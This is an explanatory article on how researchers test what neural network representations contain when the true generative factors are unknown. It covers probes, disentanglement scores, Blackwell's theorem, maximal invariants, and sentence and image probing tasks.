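# Constructed task families for testing what a neural network's representation contains when its underlying factors are unknown

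## Why a representation's contents are hard to test when the underlying factors are unknown

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers on the way to its output, and the list at a chosen layer is the network's representation of that input. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience want to know what these representations contain, for example whether an image network represents an object's position or a language model represents a word's grammatical role. The most direct test compares the numbers with the variables that produced the data, but nobody has a record of those variables for most photographs, recorded speech and ordinary text. With a constructed task family, an experimenter instead builds a set of prediction problems by a stated procedure that also supplies the correct answers, then measures how well the representation supports solving them.

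### The test with recorded factors

Suppose a short program draws a white heart on a black background, in a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, from five settings: shape, size, angle, horizontal position and vertical position. Each setting is a generative factor, a variable that helps produce the data. An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns the picture into a representation, in this case perhaps ten numbers. A task is a rule that assigns a correct answer to every picture, such as "give the horizontal position". A probe is a small model trained to predict those answers from the representation alone, while the encoder stays frozen. In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) observes that researchers usually take a high probe score to mean that the information is readable or extractable, and a low score to mean that it is absent or unusable.

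The heart comes from dSprites, a dataset that pairs every picture with its factors. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) lists 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 angles and 32 positions along each axis, and the dataset's 737,280 pictures cover every combination once. A companion dataset, 3D Shapes, has 480,000 colour pictures of simple solids, with six recorded factors: shape, size, orientation, and the colours of the floor, wall and object.

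With such records the test is straightforward. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, fitted one probe per factor on between 10 and 10,000 examples, measured its accuracy on 5,000, and averaged the results over the factors. They tried logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, and gradient-boosted trees, which can combine them in more complicated ways. Random guessing gets the shape right one time in three and the horizontal position one time in 32, so 90% accuracy on both would be good evidence that the ten numbers hold shape and position.

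Other scores measure how the representation arranges its information, especially whether it is disentangled, meaning that each number follows a single factor. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2022) sorts these scores into three families. An experimenter can hold one factor fixed and find which numbers stay constant, train a predictor of the factors and see which numbers it uses, or compute the mutual information (the strength of statistical dependence) between each factor and each number. All three methods require the factors to be recorded, and very few scores work without them.

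Scores can be unreliable even when the true factors are fully recorded. Kim and Mnih trained one network on dSprites that ignored the angle, yet an older score still gave it 100% when shape was left out of the test. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found that one common score stays perfect after a representation has lost nine of ten factors. But researchers can catch these faults because they can compare the representation with the true factors.

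### Real data have no factor record

Kim and Mnih also trained networks on 202,599 photographs of celebrities. No program generated these photographs, so there were no generation settings to predict from the representation. They could evaluate a representation only by changing one number in it at a time, having the network redraw the face, and looking at what changed. They considered this too slow and subjective for comparing methods. People can label photographs afterwards, but labels cost money, differ between annotators and leave out whatever people find hard to identify. Testing is probably even harder with data that nobody can interpret by eye.

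One way around this is to test methods on synthetic images and hope that the results carry over to real ones. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested whether they do, using a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, two rotating polarisers and a camera. The experimenters set the three colour intensities and the two polariser angles, so they knew the inputs behind every real image. A method designed to recover hidden inputs reached a correlation score of 0.89 (out of 1) on simulated images of the tunnel but only 0.29 on images from the camera. An ordinary model trained with the correct answers recovered all five inputs from the camera images, so the information was there. The other two methods they tried did not recover the inputs consistently either. A good result on synthetic data is therefore weak evidence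 that a method will recover the inputs from photographs.

The factors can also be listed in more than one way. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) gives the example of a ball on a field. The two factors of its position could be its distances along two sides of the field, or equally its distance and direction from the centre. Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit. An engineer can measure its temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately, but two physical laws relate these quantities, so only two can vary freely. A representation that holds only temperature and current leaves out half of the quantities, but the other two can be calculated from them. Whether it should count as incomplete depends on the purpose and can't be determined from the representation alone.

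### Why more data would not help

Unsupervised methods, which receive data without labels, cannot in general find the factors underlying that data. Locatello and colleagues proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018).

A case with two factors contains the whole idea. Suppose a program draws a dot whose horizontal position is z₁ and whose brightness is z₂, both measured from their averages. It picks z₁ and z₂ independently from the standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Now define two new variables:

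u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The map from (z₁, z₂) to (u₁, u₂) is a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a flip. The probability density of (z₁, z₂) is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. The map preserves that distance, since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂², so u₁ and u₂ are also independent standard Gaussians. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) compare the distribution to a ball, which looks the same after any turn.

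A second program picks u₁ and u₂ independently, computes z₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2, and draws the dot. A dot at position 1 with brightness 1 comes from the settings (1, 1) in the first program and (√2, 0) in the second. Any given picture is equally likely under either program, but the factors differ, since raising u₁ alone both moves the dot to the right and brightens it. A representation consisting of z₁ and z₂ is therefore perfectly disentangled if the first program made the data, but thoroughly mixed if the second did. An unsupervised method receives only pictures, and no number of pictures can reveal which program made them.

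The general theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations can mix such factors so that each new variable depends on all the original ones, while the overall distribution stays the same. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes one construction for non-Gaussian factors, which converts them to Gaussians, rotates them, and converts them back. Locatello and colleagues expect something similar to hold for dependent factors, but the proof does not cover them.

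They also trained more than 14,000 models on eight datasets to see how much this matters in practice. The choice of training objective explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the objective's main setting raised that to 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without factor labels.

The theorem still allows the factors to be recovered under additional assumptions. Simon and colleagues prove that the factors can be recovered, up to their order and the scale of each, if each factor changes the data in a direction perpendicular to the others, all combinations of factor values can occur, and some further technical conditions hold. Zheng and colleagues start from a representation that already equals the Gaussian factors up to a rotation, and mainly need to assume that no two factors affect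 exactly the same set of observed variables. Assumptions like these may well hold for some data, but a collection of photographs has no record of the true factors against which to check the recovered ones.

The impossibility concerns only which variables count as the factors; the representation contains the same amount of information either way. In the dot example, if a linear probe (one that computes only a weighted sum of its inputs) can predict z₁ and z₂ exactly, a linear probe can also predict u₁ and u₂ exactly. If the variables are recombined by a curved transformation instead of a rotation, a linear probe can succeed on one set and fail on the other, so the score depends partly on which set the experimenter chose.

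### Four claims in "the network knows X"

Even when everyone agrees on the factor being tested for, such as the position of the heart, a good probe score doesn't settle what it means to say that the network "knows" it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several things people can mean by a representation, including that it carries information, that the information is useful for the system's goals, that its format is usable, and that the system actually uses it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds the question of how a network generalises. Interpreting a test score requires separating four claims: that the information is present, that a simple probe can extract it, that it shapes how the network generalises to new tasks, and that the network uses it in its computation.

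The claim that X is present in a representation is very weak. It requires only that the representation vary with X in some way, which can be tested with any decoder, however elaborate, or by trying to reconstruct the input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that transformers, the standard kind of language model, give different texts different representations, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations. Different texts already have different representations before training. Anything that someone could work out from a text is therefore present in an untrained model's representation, so showing that it is present in a trained model's is almost no evidence of what that model has learned.

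Whether a simple probe can extract a piece of information depends on the format in which the representation holds it. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals contain the identity of the object in view, since the rest of the visual system works it out from them, but not in a form that a linear probe could read. The usual test of format is a linear probe on a frozen representation. This test needs a baseline, partly because a probe can learn a task by itself and partly because untrained networks do surprisingly well. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two known variables through a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both variables almost perfectly, as it did from a trained network. When they instead predicted the representation from the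 variables, the variables accounted for about 20% of the variation in the random network's representation and 99% in that of a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

A network could pass the linear-probe test and still ignore X when it learns something new. An experimenter can test whether X affects generalisation by adapting the network to small datasets whose answers depend only on X and examining how it fills in the remaining cases. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, then trained it further on a small set of gravitational forces. The forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law with no resemblance to Newton's. They also note that ordinary probes cannot show which description of the world a network relies on when several are readable from its representation.

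Whether a network uses information in its own computation is a causal question, so testing it requires changing or removing that information inside the network and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. A probe score cannot replace this test, because the experimenter trains the probe separately, after the network has finished learning, and the probe may detect information the network does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access. Baker and colleagues describe clear evidence of use in the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain. Electrical stimulation there makes people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. However, evidence that information is used need not reveal its format.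 Biologists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain makes it snap at prey, but they still debate exactly what the activity there encodes.

### Answers the experimenter can compute

Most of these tests need correct answers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states that training a classifier as a probe requires knowing the ground truth. Any rule that the experimenter can apply to give each input an answer can supply that ground truth, even if the answer is not a generative factor. The score then measures performance on that task, and the experimenter doesn't have to claim that the task matches a variable in the process that produced the photograph. The answers can come from three places.

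The most familiar source of exact answers is the input itself, or an edit to it. A computer can calculate the average brightness of the left half of any photograph. It can also mirror half of the photographs, record which ones, and train a probe to tell mirrored from unmirrored. The answers are exact even though nobody knows the factors that produced the photographs.

Random labels don't depend on any property of the picture. For example, an experimenter can take a thousand photographs, flip a coin for each, and record the result as its label. A probe can reproduce these labels only to the extent that the photographs have distinct representations.

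A postulated state is a hypothesis that assigns every input to a hidden condition. For a network trained on records of the board game Othello, the input is a sequence of moves and the postulated state is the position on the board. Vafa and colleagues generate tasks from this postulated state by randomly giving each position a 0 or a 1, so two sequences that lead to the same board always have the same answer. These answers follow from the hypothesis whether or not the network's computation involves anything like a board.

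## Why a set of tasks can stand in for the factors

These sources supply exact answers, but the answers need not match any generative factor. Statistics provides an argument that a good score on them can still reveal what a representation contains. In 1951 David Blackwell proved that ranking two sources of information by their usefulness for every possible decision gives the same result as ranking them by their content.

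### Comparing signals by the decisions they support

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) presents the theorem using a person who does not know the state of the world. A signal is an observation whose probabilities depend on the state, such as the result of a medical test. A decision problem is a list of actions with a payoff for each action in each state. The person sees the signal, picks an action and receives the payoff. The value of the signal is how much it raises the best average payoff the person can achieve.

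A signal B is a garbling of a signal A if someone who sees only A could produce B by processing A or adding random noise. According to Blackwell's theorem, A is at least as valuable as B in every decision problem exactly when B is a garbling of A.

One of Liang's examples has two equally likely states. Signal B indicates the right state with probability 3/4, and signal A consists of two independent observations of B. B is a garbling of A, because anyone with both observations can ignore the second. If the task is to name the state, both signals allow 75% accuracy, since the second observation either agrees with the first or leaves the odds even. The difference in content shows up in a second task, where a correct answer wins 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and declining to answer scores 0. After one observation, answering gains 3/4 − 4 × 1/4 = −1/4 points on average, so it is better to decline.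 Two observations agree 5/8 of the time and are then right with probability 9/10, so answering when they agree gains 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 points on average.

If B is a garbling of A, anyone who has A can produce B and then act as they would have with B, so A is at least as useful for every task. For the other half of the proof, suppose that B is not a garbling of A. Then B allows some pattern of behaviour (a probability for each action in each state) that A does not. The patterns that A allows form a convex set, so a plane separates them from the extra pattern, and the coefficients of that plane are payoffs under which B gives a strictly higher expected payoff. A task that reveals the difference therefore always exists, but constructing it this way requires full knowledge of both signals, which an experimenter with an unfamiliar network does not have.

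The theorem applies to a network if the input is treated as the state and the representation as the signal. Most representations involve no noise, so one is a garbling of another when the first can be computed from the second. In a plain feedforward network, each layer depends only on the layer before it, so a probe that can compute any function can do no better on any task from a later layer than from an earlier one.

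Many pairs of signals have no ranking. Liang sets an exercise with three equally likely states and two tasks: telling whether the state is the first one, and whether it is the second. Suppose one signal reveals only the answer to the first task, and another only the answer to the second. Each signal allows 100% accuracy on its own task and 67% on the other, and neither is a garbling of the other. Two representations can differ in the same way, as when one holds only an object's position and the other only its colour. A single overall score would rank one above the other, but the order would depend on the mix of tasks.

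Blackwell's theorem also requires every decision problem, and nobody can test them all. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, worked out which other rankings can be described both by payoffs and by added information. For a ranking to have both descriptions, its set of problems must include the problem of choosing between any two problems in the set after seeing the signal. For anyone who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, adding all these choices brings back every decision problem. A ranking that uses fewer problems, and so orders pairs that Blackwell's theorem leaves unordered, therefore has no equivalent description in terms of information. An experimenter who wants fewer tasks can make the state coarser by dropping some distinctions between inputs and keeping every task about what remains.

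### Tasks that ignore the same differences

Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*. They wanted to know how few bits a computer must store about an image if only algorithms will ever use it.

The argument starts with an equivalence relation, which specifies which inputs count as the same. For example, two photographs might be equivalent if they differ only in brightness. A task is invariant under the relation if equivalent inputs always have the same answer probabilities. Telling whether a photograph contains a dog is invariant under changes of brightness, but estimating the time of day from the light is not.

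They measure performance by log loss. A predictor that gives probability q to the correct answer has a loss of −log₂ q bits, which is 0 for a certain and correct prediction and 1 for a prediction of 50%. Let R[Y | Z] be the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach when it predicts the answer Y from the representation Z, and R[Y | X] the lowest it can reach from the input X. The worst-case excess risk is the largest gap between them over all invariant tasks:

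D = max over invariant Y of (R[Y | Z] − R[Y | X])

If D is zero, the representation is as good as the original input for every invariant task. This definition is no help by itself, because the set of invariant tasks is usually infinite. Dubois and colleagues get around the problem with a maximal invariant, a function M that gives two inputs the same value exactly when they are equivalent. For arrows that count as the same after any rotation, the length of the arrow is a maximal invariant. One always exists, since M can simply label each group of equivalent inputs. Their result is that

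D = R[M(X) | Z]

The worst loss over all invariant tasks therefore equals the loss on one task, predicting the maximal invariant M. This result requires M to have countably many possible values and finite entropy (average uncertainty in bits). Data that a computer stores with finite precision meets the first condition, and a similar result covers continuous values under squared error.

The lowest log loss R[Y | Z] equals the entropy H[Y | Z], the uncertainty about Y that remains once Z is known. For an invariant task, the input contains no information about Y beyond what M contains, so R[Y | X] = H[Y | M, Z]. The excess risk is then H[Y | Z] − H[Y | M, Z], which is the information that Y and M share once Z is known. This quantity is symmetric in Y and M, so it also equals H[M | Z] − H[M | Y, Z]. The last term cannot be negative, so no invariant task has an excess risk above H[M | Z]. Predicting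 M is an invariant task and reaches this limit.

This resolves part of the difficulty with generative factors. In the dot example, no data could show whether the program had used position and brightness (z₁, z₂) or the mixed variables (u₁, u₂). But both pairs are maximal invariants of the same relation, under which two pictures are equivalent if their dots have the same position and brightness. Dubois and colleagues prove that any two maximal invariants of a relation are relabellings of each other. An experimenter can therefore test whether a representation distinguishes all pictures whose factors differ, without deciding which variables are the real ones.

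The relation still has to be chosen, and the choice strongly affects what a representation must contain. Dubois and colleagues trained a compressor on handwritten digits under three sets of edits, none of which changed which digit the image showed. It used 185.3 bits per image under the mildest set, 79.0 under the next and 5.7 under the most drastic. They also built an image compressor from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, which roughly amounts to treating pictures with the same caption as equivalent. On the ImageNet photographs it used about 1,100 times fewer bits than the JPEG files, and a classifier reached 76.3% accuracy on the compressed versions, against 76.1% for a comparable model working from the full images. However, the outlines of objects are irrelevant under the caption relation, and Dubois and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to trace them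 from the compressed version.

### Ten coin flips

Dubois and colleagues illustrate the saving with coin flips. Ten flips of a fair coin, for example, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences, so recording the whole sequence takes 10 bits. Suppose that the only tasks that matter are those whose answers don't depend on the order of the flips. Two sequences are then equivalent exactly when they have the same number of heads, K, so K is a maximal invariant.

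The probability of k heads is the number of sequences with k heads divided by 1,024. It runs from 1/1,024 for no heads to 252/1,024 for five. The average information in K is

H(K) = −Σ P(k) log₂ P(k) ≈ 2.71 bits

The other 7.29 bits describe only the order of the flips. A representation that holds only K can support, without loss, every task that doesn't depend on that order, including tasks nobody has thought of yet.

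A representation that holds only the parity of K, meaning whether the number of heads is even or odd, is enough to answer "is the number of heads even?" perfectly. For "were there six or more heads?" it is no better than always answering no, which is right 62.3% of the time. An even count is six or more exactly half the time, so knowing that the count is even gives no reason to switch to yes. The table gives the best possible accuracy for each representation. Its last column is a task outside the order-blind family.

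| Representation | Bits | Even number of heads? | Six or more heads? | Was the first flip heads? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequence | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Number of heads | 2.71 | 100% | 100% | 62.3% |
| Parity only | 1 | 100% | 62.3% | 50% |
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 62.3% | 50% |

Parity carries 1 of the 2.71 bits in K, leaving 1.71 bits of uncertainty. By the theorem, this is also the largest excess loss that parity can have on any order-blind task. On "six or more heads" the excess loss is about 0.91 bits. An experimenter who tested only for evenness would have seen a perfect score and missed the 1.71-bit gap.

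### Networks trained on many tasks

According to related results on training, if a network has learned to solve enough different tasks from one shared representation, that representation must contain the underlying variables.

*Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2025) proves a version of this for networks that gather evidence over time. The hidden factors are the coordinates of a point in D-dimensional space. At each step the network receives a noisy measurement of the point, passed through a fixed and possibly complicated transformation that always gives different measurements different results. Each task is to decide which side of a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) the point lies on. The network answers all the tasks at once from the same representation.

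The theorem assumes that the network answers optimally, meaning that for each task it outputs the exact probability that the point is on the positive side of the boundary, given the observations so far. It also assumes that the observations contain some noise, that there are at least D tasks, and that the directions of the boundaries span the space. Under these assumptions, the representation must contain the best available estimate of the point.

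Suppose that the network has made t observations with noise of standard deviation σ, and that its best estimate of the point lies at distance k from a boundary. The correct probability for that task is Φ(k√t/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. The distance can therefore be calculated from the probability. With σ = 0.2 and t = 4, an output of 84% means that the estimate is about 0.1 beyond the boundary, and an output of 50% means that it is exactly on it. If two tasks give these outputs and their boundaries are the vertical and horizontal axes of a plane, respectively, the estimate is at (0.1, 0). A phone can find its position from its distances to several masts in much the same way.

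Without noise, the optimal outputs would all be 0 or 1 and show only which side of each boundary the point was on. If all the boundaries were parallel, the outputs would show nothing about the point's position along them. Vafidis and colleagues also show that when the output layer uses a standard S-shaped function, a linear probe can recover the estimate almost exactly. When there are far more random boundaries than dimensions, the representation also becomes disentangled, with the factors along perpendicular directions.

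They tested this by training recurrent networks on a two-dimensional space and fitting a linear probe to read the coordinates. They fitted the probe on three quarters of the space and tested it on the remaining quarter, where its median r² was 0.96 (1 would be perfect). In spaces with more dimensions, results were poor with fewer than D tasks and improved with D or more. Small transformers were almost perfect with D or more tasks. More noise during training also improved results, and three tasks with extra noise could match twelve without it. The method still worked when the factors were strongly correlated, and failed sharply only when the correlation was perfect.

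*Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (Chen, Horwood and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for tasks whose answers are numbers. Each answer is a weighted sum of d hidden factors, and the network predicts it as a weighted sum of d learned features. If the network makes the correct predictions on d tasks with linearly independent weights, there are d independent equations linking the features to the factors. Solving them shows that the features equal the factors up to an invertible linear map. To show that the features match the factors up to order and scale, Chen and colleagues must also assume that which factors cause the answer, and which result from it, varies between tasks.

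Only part of this applies to testing a trained network. If a probe reads a frozen representation and gives exactly the right probabilities for enough boundaries, the same algebra recovers the hidden point from its outputs, so the representation must contain that information. But a powerful enough probe could also compute those probabilities from the raw observations. In the experiments of Vafidis and colleagues, the network itself had to remove the noise and undo the transformation, which left very little for the output layer to do. In a test, the probe may do both instead. An experimenter who doesn't know the factors also can't check that the boundaries are flat in the space of factors or that they span it. Most tests report only accuracy, which doesn't show whether the probabilities are right.

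### When the probe has no limits

Blackwell's theorem and the result on maximal invariants both assume a probe that can compute anything, so they do not establish what a practical probe can extract from a representation. Suppose a program encrypts every photograph with a fixed key and uses the encrypted file as the representation. No two photographs give the same file, so the file determines the photograph and therefore every maximal invariant. R[M(X) | Z] is then zero for every equivalence relation, and the encrypted file passes every task that the photograph does, but no practical probe could tell from it whether the photograph shows a dog.

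Nor can a representation contain more than the input. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, processing X into Z can lose information about a label T but never add any:

I(T; X) ≥ I(T; Z)

Here I stands for mutual information. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this to BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. They assumed that different sentences always give different vectors, which Nikolaou and colleagues later proved for transformers. Under this assumption the vectors determine the sentence, so applying the inequality in both directions shows that the vectors and the sentence contain exactly the same information about grammar. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, with a perfect probe, the experiment can yield insights only into the language, not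 the representation.

Their measurements also show how far real probes are from perfect. They estimated how much BERT's vectors reveal about parts of speech in eleven languages, and compared them with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In principle BERT can't do worse, because its vectors determine the word, which determines the fastText vector. For each estimate they trained 50 deep probes and kept the best, but BERT scored better in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. The true uncertainty can't be higher with BERT, so the difference must come from the limited probes and training data. The scores probably reflect how easily a probe can learn to extract the information more than how much is there.

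When an unlimited probe fails, the representation must lack the information, as when only the parity of the coin flips is kept. Success is much less informative, because it may show only that the representation keeps its inputs distinct, as the encrypted file does. A real probe, however, may fail only because it is too weak. Dubois and colleagues note a related caveat about their own method, that a compressed representation may keep the information in a form that is hard to learn from. Limiting the probe makes the format matter again, but the result then depends on the limit.

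One way to rule out a weak probe is to calculate the best possible score. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) does this for a fixed set of options and a fixed test distribution, comparing the losses that different rules could reach from the same representation. If even the best rule leaves a gap, the representation must have lost something that the choice requires. Dubois and colleagues ran a simpler check on their compressed photographs, looking for images with the same code but different labels. They concluded that the codes had lost nothing needed for those labels.

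### What a finite set of tasks leaves open

Any finite set of tasks defines an equivalence relation in which two inputs are equivalent if they have the same answer on every task. The list of answers is a maximal invariant for that relation. Perfect scores show that the representation determines this list, but not whether it preserves finer distinctions. Ten yes-or-no tasks can separate inputs into at most 2^10 = 1,024 groups, and telling a million photographs apart takes at least 20 such tasks. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* contains a similar result for choices among options. If every situation has one option that is clearly best, a representation only needs to record which one.

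A finite set of tasks can still be enough when its answers together determine the maximal invariant of the larger family. In the coin example, the number of heads runs from 0 to 10, so it can be written with four binary digits. Reporting each digit is a yes-or-no task, and the last digit is the parity. A representation that passes all four tasks determines the number of heads, so it can support every order-blind task. This still holds approximately when there are small errors, because the uncertainty about the whole number is at most the sum of the uncertainties about its digits. If the average loss is 0.05 bits on each of the four tasks, the excess loss on any order-blind task is at most 0.2 bits.

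This works because the experimenter chose the relation and could check that the four answers cover it. If the relation is "produced by the same factors" and nobody knows the factors, the experimenter can't make that check, and two inputs with different factors may have the same answer on every task in the set. Drawing tasks at random avoids having to pick the distinctions by hand, but it replaces the worst case with an average, which can hide a complete failure. Suppose a representation gives identical vectors to two photographs out of a million and a distinct vector to each of the others. It would do almost perfectly on average, but no probe could use it to tell those two photographs apart.

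## Tasks whose answers are computed from the input or from an edit to it

In these tasks, a probe must report a property of the input (such as the number of words in a sentence), recover the setting of an edit (such as the angle of a rotation), or distinguish edited inputs from intact ones. The main risk is that the probe can get the answer from an easier cue, such as a trace left by the editing software.

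### Properties of a sentence

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, built ten tasks for sentence embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole sentence. They took sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books. Each task had 100,000 sentences for training the probe, 10,000 for choosing its settings and 10,000 for testing it, with equal numbers of sentences for each answer.

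Two of the tasks need only the sentence's words. In one, the probe sorts sentences into six length ranges. For the other, Conneau and colleagues picked 1,000 words of medium frequency and kept sentences that contain exactly one of them, and the probe has to identify that word. Five more tasks need a grammatical analysis from an automatic parser. In these, the probe predicts the depth of the sentence's parse tree, the sequence of its main phrases, the tense of its main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, or whether its object is singular or plural. The last three tasks involve altered sentences.

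Equal numbers of each answer prevent a probe from scoring well by always giving the most common one, but it can still score well by using an easier property that correlates with the answer. For example, long sentences tend to have deep parse trees, so a probe could estimate depth from length. Conneau and colleagues therefore sampled the sentences so that depth and length were no longer related. To check this, they trained a classifier on length alone. Its accuracy was 18.1%, compared with 17.9% for always choosing the most common depth.

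The tense task was harder to fix. No main verb in the test sentences had been a main verb in training, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising a list of past-tense verbs. But the other verbs in a sentence usually share the main verb's tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences that tense was the most common one. Averaging the vectors of all the words, which discards their order, gave 89.1% accuracy. A high score on this task is therefore weak evidence that a representation distinguishes the main verb from the others. Better evidence would require sentences where the main verb's tense differs from that of the other verbs.

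Answers from a parser, unlike word counts, also include the parser's mistakes. A linguist checked 200 sentences per task and found that the parser was right about tree depth in 84% of them and about subject number in 88%. One group of encoders, trained to reproduce this parser's output, scored about 95% on subject number, and Conneau and colleagues point out that they had probably learned its mistakes. Those mistakes would be less likely to match the answers if the answers came from a different parser, though two parsers may share some errors.

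Low scores can also mislead. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it, so its representation of a sentence should contain the words. Yet the probe identified the right word for only 17.5% of sentences with one autoencoder, compared with 91.6% with the average of word vectors. The same autoencoder scored 99.1% on sentence length. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it stores the words in a complicated form that their probe could not decode.

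### Questions about an image

Training a separate probe for each property is laborious when there are many. In *Generative Embedding Benchmark*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to answer questions about an image from its embedding alone. A small adapter converts the embedding into a vector that takes the place of one word in the language model's input. They trained a separate copy of the language model for each embedding model, using the same 738,000 conversations about images, and kept the embedding model frozen.

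The test has 900 questions, divided equally among everyday scenes, text in photographs, and documents such as charts and receipts. Li and colleagues took the answers from existing question sets instead of computing them with a program, and kept only questions that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, could answer from the full image. The method would work equally well with computed answers, such as the number of red pixels.

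The seven embedding models scored between 28.3% and 33.2%. A small model that received the full image scored 84.3%. Because some questions are easy to guess, Li and colleagues also tested the language model without useful information about the image. With the correct embedding from one embedding model, it scored 32.9%, about 12 points more than when they replaced the embedding with zeros (20.3%) or with the embedding of a different image (21.1%).

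The best scores were 62.7% on everyday scenes, 23.7% on text in photographs and 15.2% on documents. These figures probably overstate the advantage of everyday scenes, because more than half of the questions about everyday scenes have yes-or-no answers. Still, a single vector likely loses much of the exact wording and numbers in an image.

How much it loses is less certain, because the score also depends on the language model's training. On an earlier set of questions, the score was 30.7% after training on 25,000 conversations and 57.0% after training on all 738,000. Li and colleagues did not show that more training would have stopped helping at that point, so a low score may partly reflect too little training of the language model.

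Giving the embedding model the question along with the image raised the best score to 65.6%. But a model that receives the question can compute the answer and store only that, so this version does not measure what the embedding of an image alone contains. It is useful for choosing an embedding model for a known question.

### Intact and altered sentences

The other three tasks by Conneau and colleagues require the probe to distinguish intact sentences from altered ones. In the word-swap task, half of the test sentences have two adjacent words exchanged, as in "What you are doing out there?" A probe that always gives the same answer is right half the time. A probe that uses the average of the word vectors does little better, at 50.8%, because swapping words doesn't change the average.

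A swap often creates a pair of words that rarely occur together, and a probe can detect this without any information about grammar. Conneau and colleagues measured the effect with a simple classifier based on how often words and word pairs occur in intact and swapped sentences, which reached 63.8% accuracy.

The 21 trained encoders scored from 54.5% to 83.6%. Six scored below the simple classifier's 63.8%, so their scores are little evidence that they represent grammatical order. The highest score came from an encoder trained to output parse trees. Most of the others that beat the classifier scored between 65% and 74%, and one encoder reached 70.6% with random weights. Even a score above the classifier's doesn't rule out rare pairs as the explanation, because the encoders started from word vectors trained on much more text, which may give a better estimate of which words belong together.

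One fix is to choose edits that leave the frequency of word pairs roughly unchanged. Conneau and colleagues did this in a second task, which replaces one noun or verb with another that forms about equally common pairs with the neighbouring words but usually makes the sentence odd. The classifier based on word pairs scored 39.9% on this task, and they concluded that word pairs no longer revealed the edit.

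However, 39.9% is well below the 50% expected from guessing, and reversing every answer would give 60.1%, so some clue remained and led the classifier to wrong answers. The clue may have come from another precaution, which kept any replacement word from appearing in both the training and test sets. If "spoonful" marks altered sentences in training, it can appear in the test set only where an author originally wrote it. A classifier that learned to treat "spoonful" as a sign of alteration would then be wrong more often than right.

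The third task swaps the two halves of a sentence, so "it rained, but we went out" becomes "we went out, but it rained". Conneau and colleagues balanced the lengths of the halves so that the position of "but" would not reveal the change. The pair-based classifier scored 55.7% and the best encoder 76.2%.

In all three tasks, the label records whether the program altered the sentence, but an altered sentence can still be acceptable. In one sentence, the program replaced a cork pulled from a bottle with an onion, and the result was arguably no stranger than the original. Human judges agreed with the labels for 98% of sentences in the word-swap task, 85% in the reversal task and 81.2% in the replacement task. An encoder that scores far above human judges is probably detecting traces of the editing.

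### Edits with a known setting

In an edit-recovery task, the program applies an edit to every input and the probe has to recover its setting, such as the angle of a rotation, the position of a crop or the size of a colour shift. The experimenter can draw the setting T at random, without regard to the original image X. The two then share no information:

I(T; X) = 0

Anything the representation reveals about T must therefore have come through the edit. Properties that photographs already have offer no such guarantee. Photographers choose camera settings to suit the subject, and may use a particular focal length for birds, for example. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) wanted to know whether representations reveal these settings, so they covered 95% of each photograph to hide the subject before testing for the camera.

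The probe may receive the representation of the edited image alone, or those of both the original and the edited image. It can recover a rotation from the edited image alone only if the representation contains evidence of which way is up, such as the position of the sky. With both images, the probe can compare the two representations, which only need to change in a regular way with the angle. The single-image task is therefore more informative about whether the representation captures the content of the scene.

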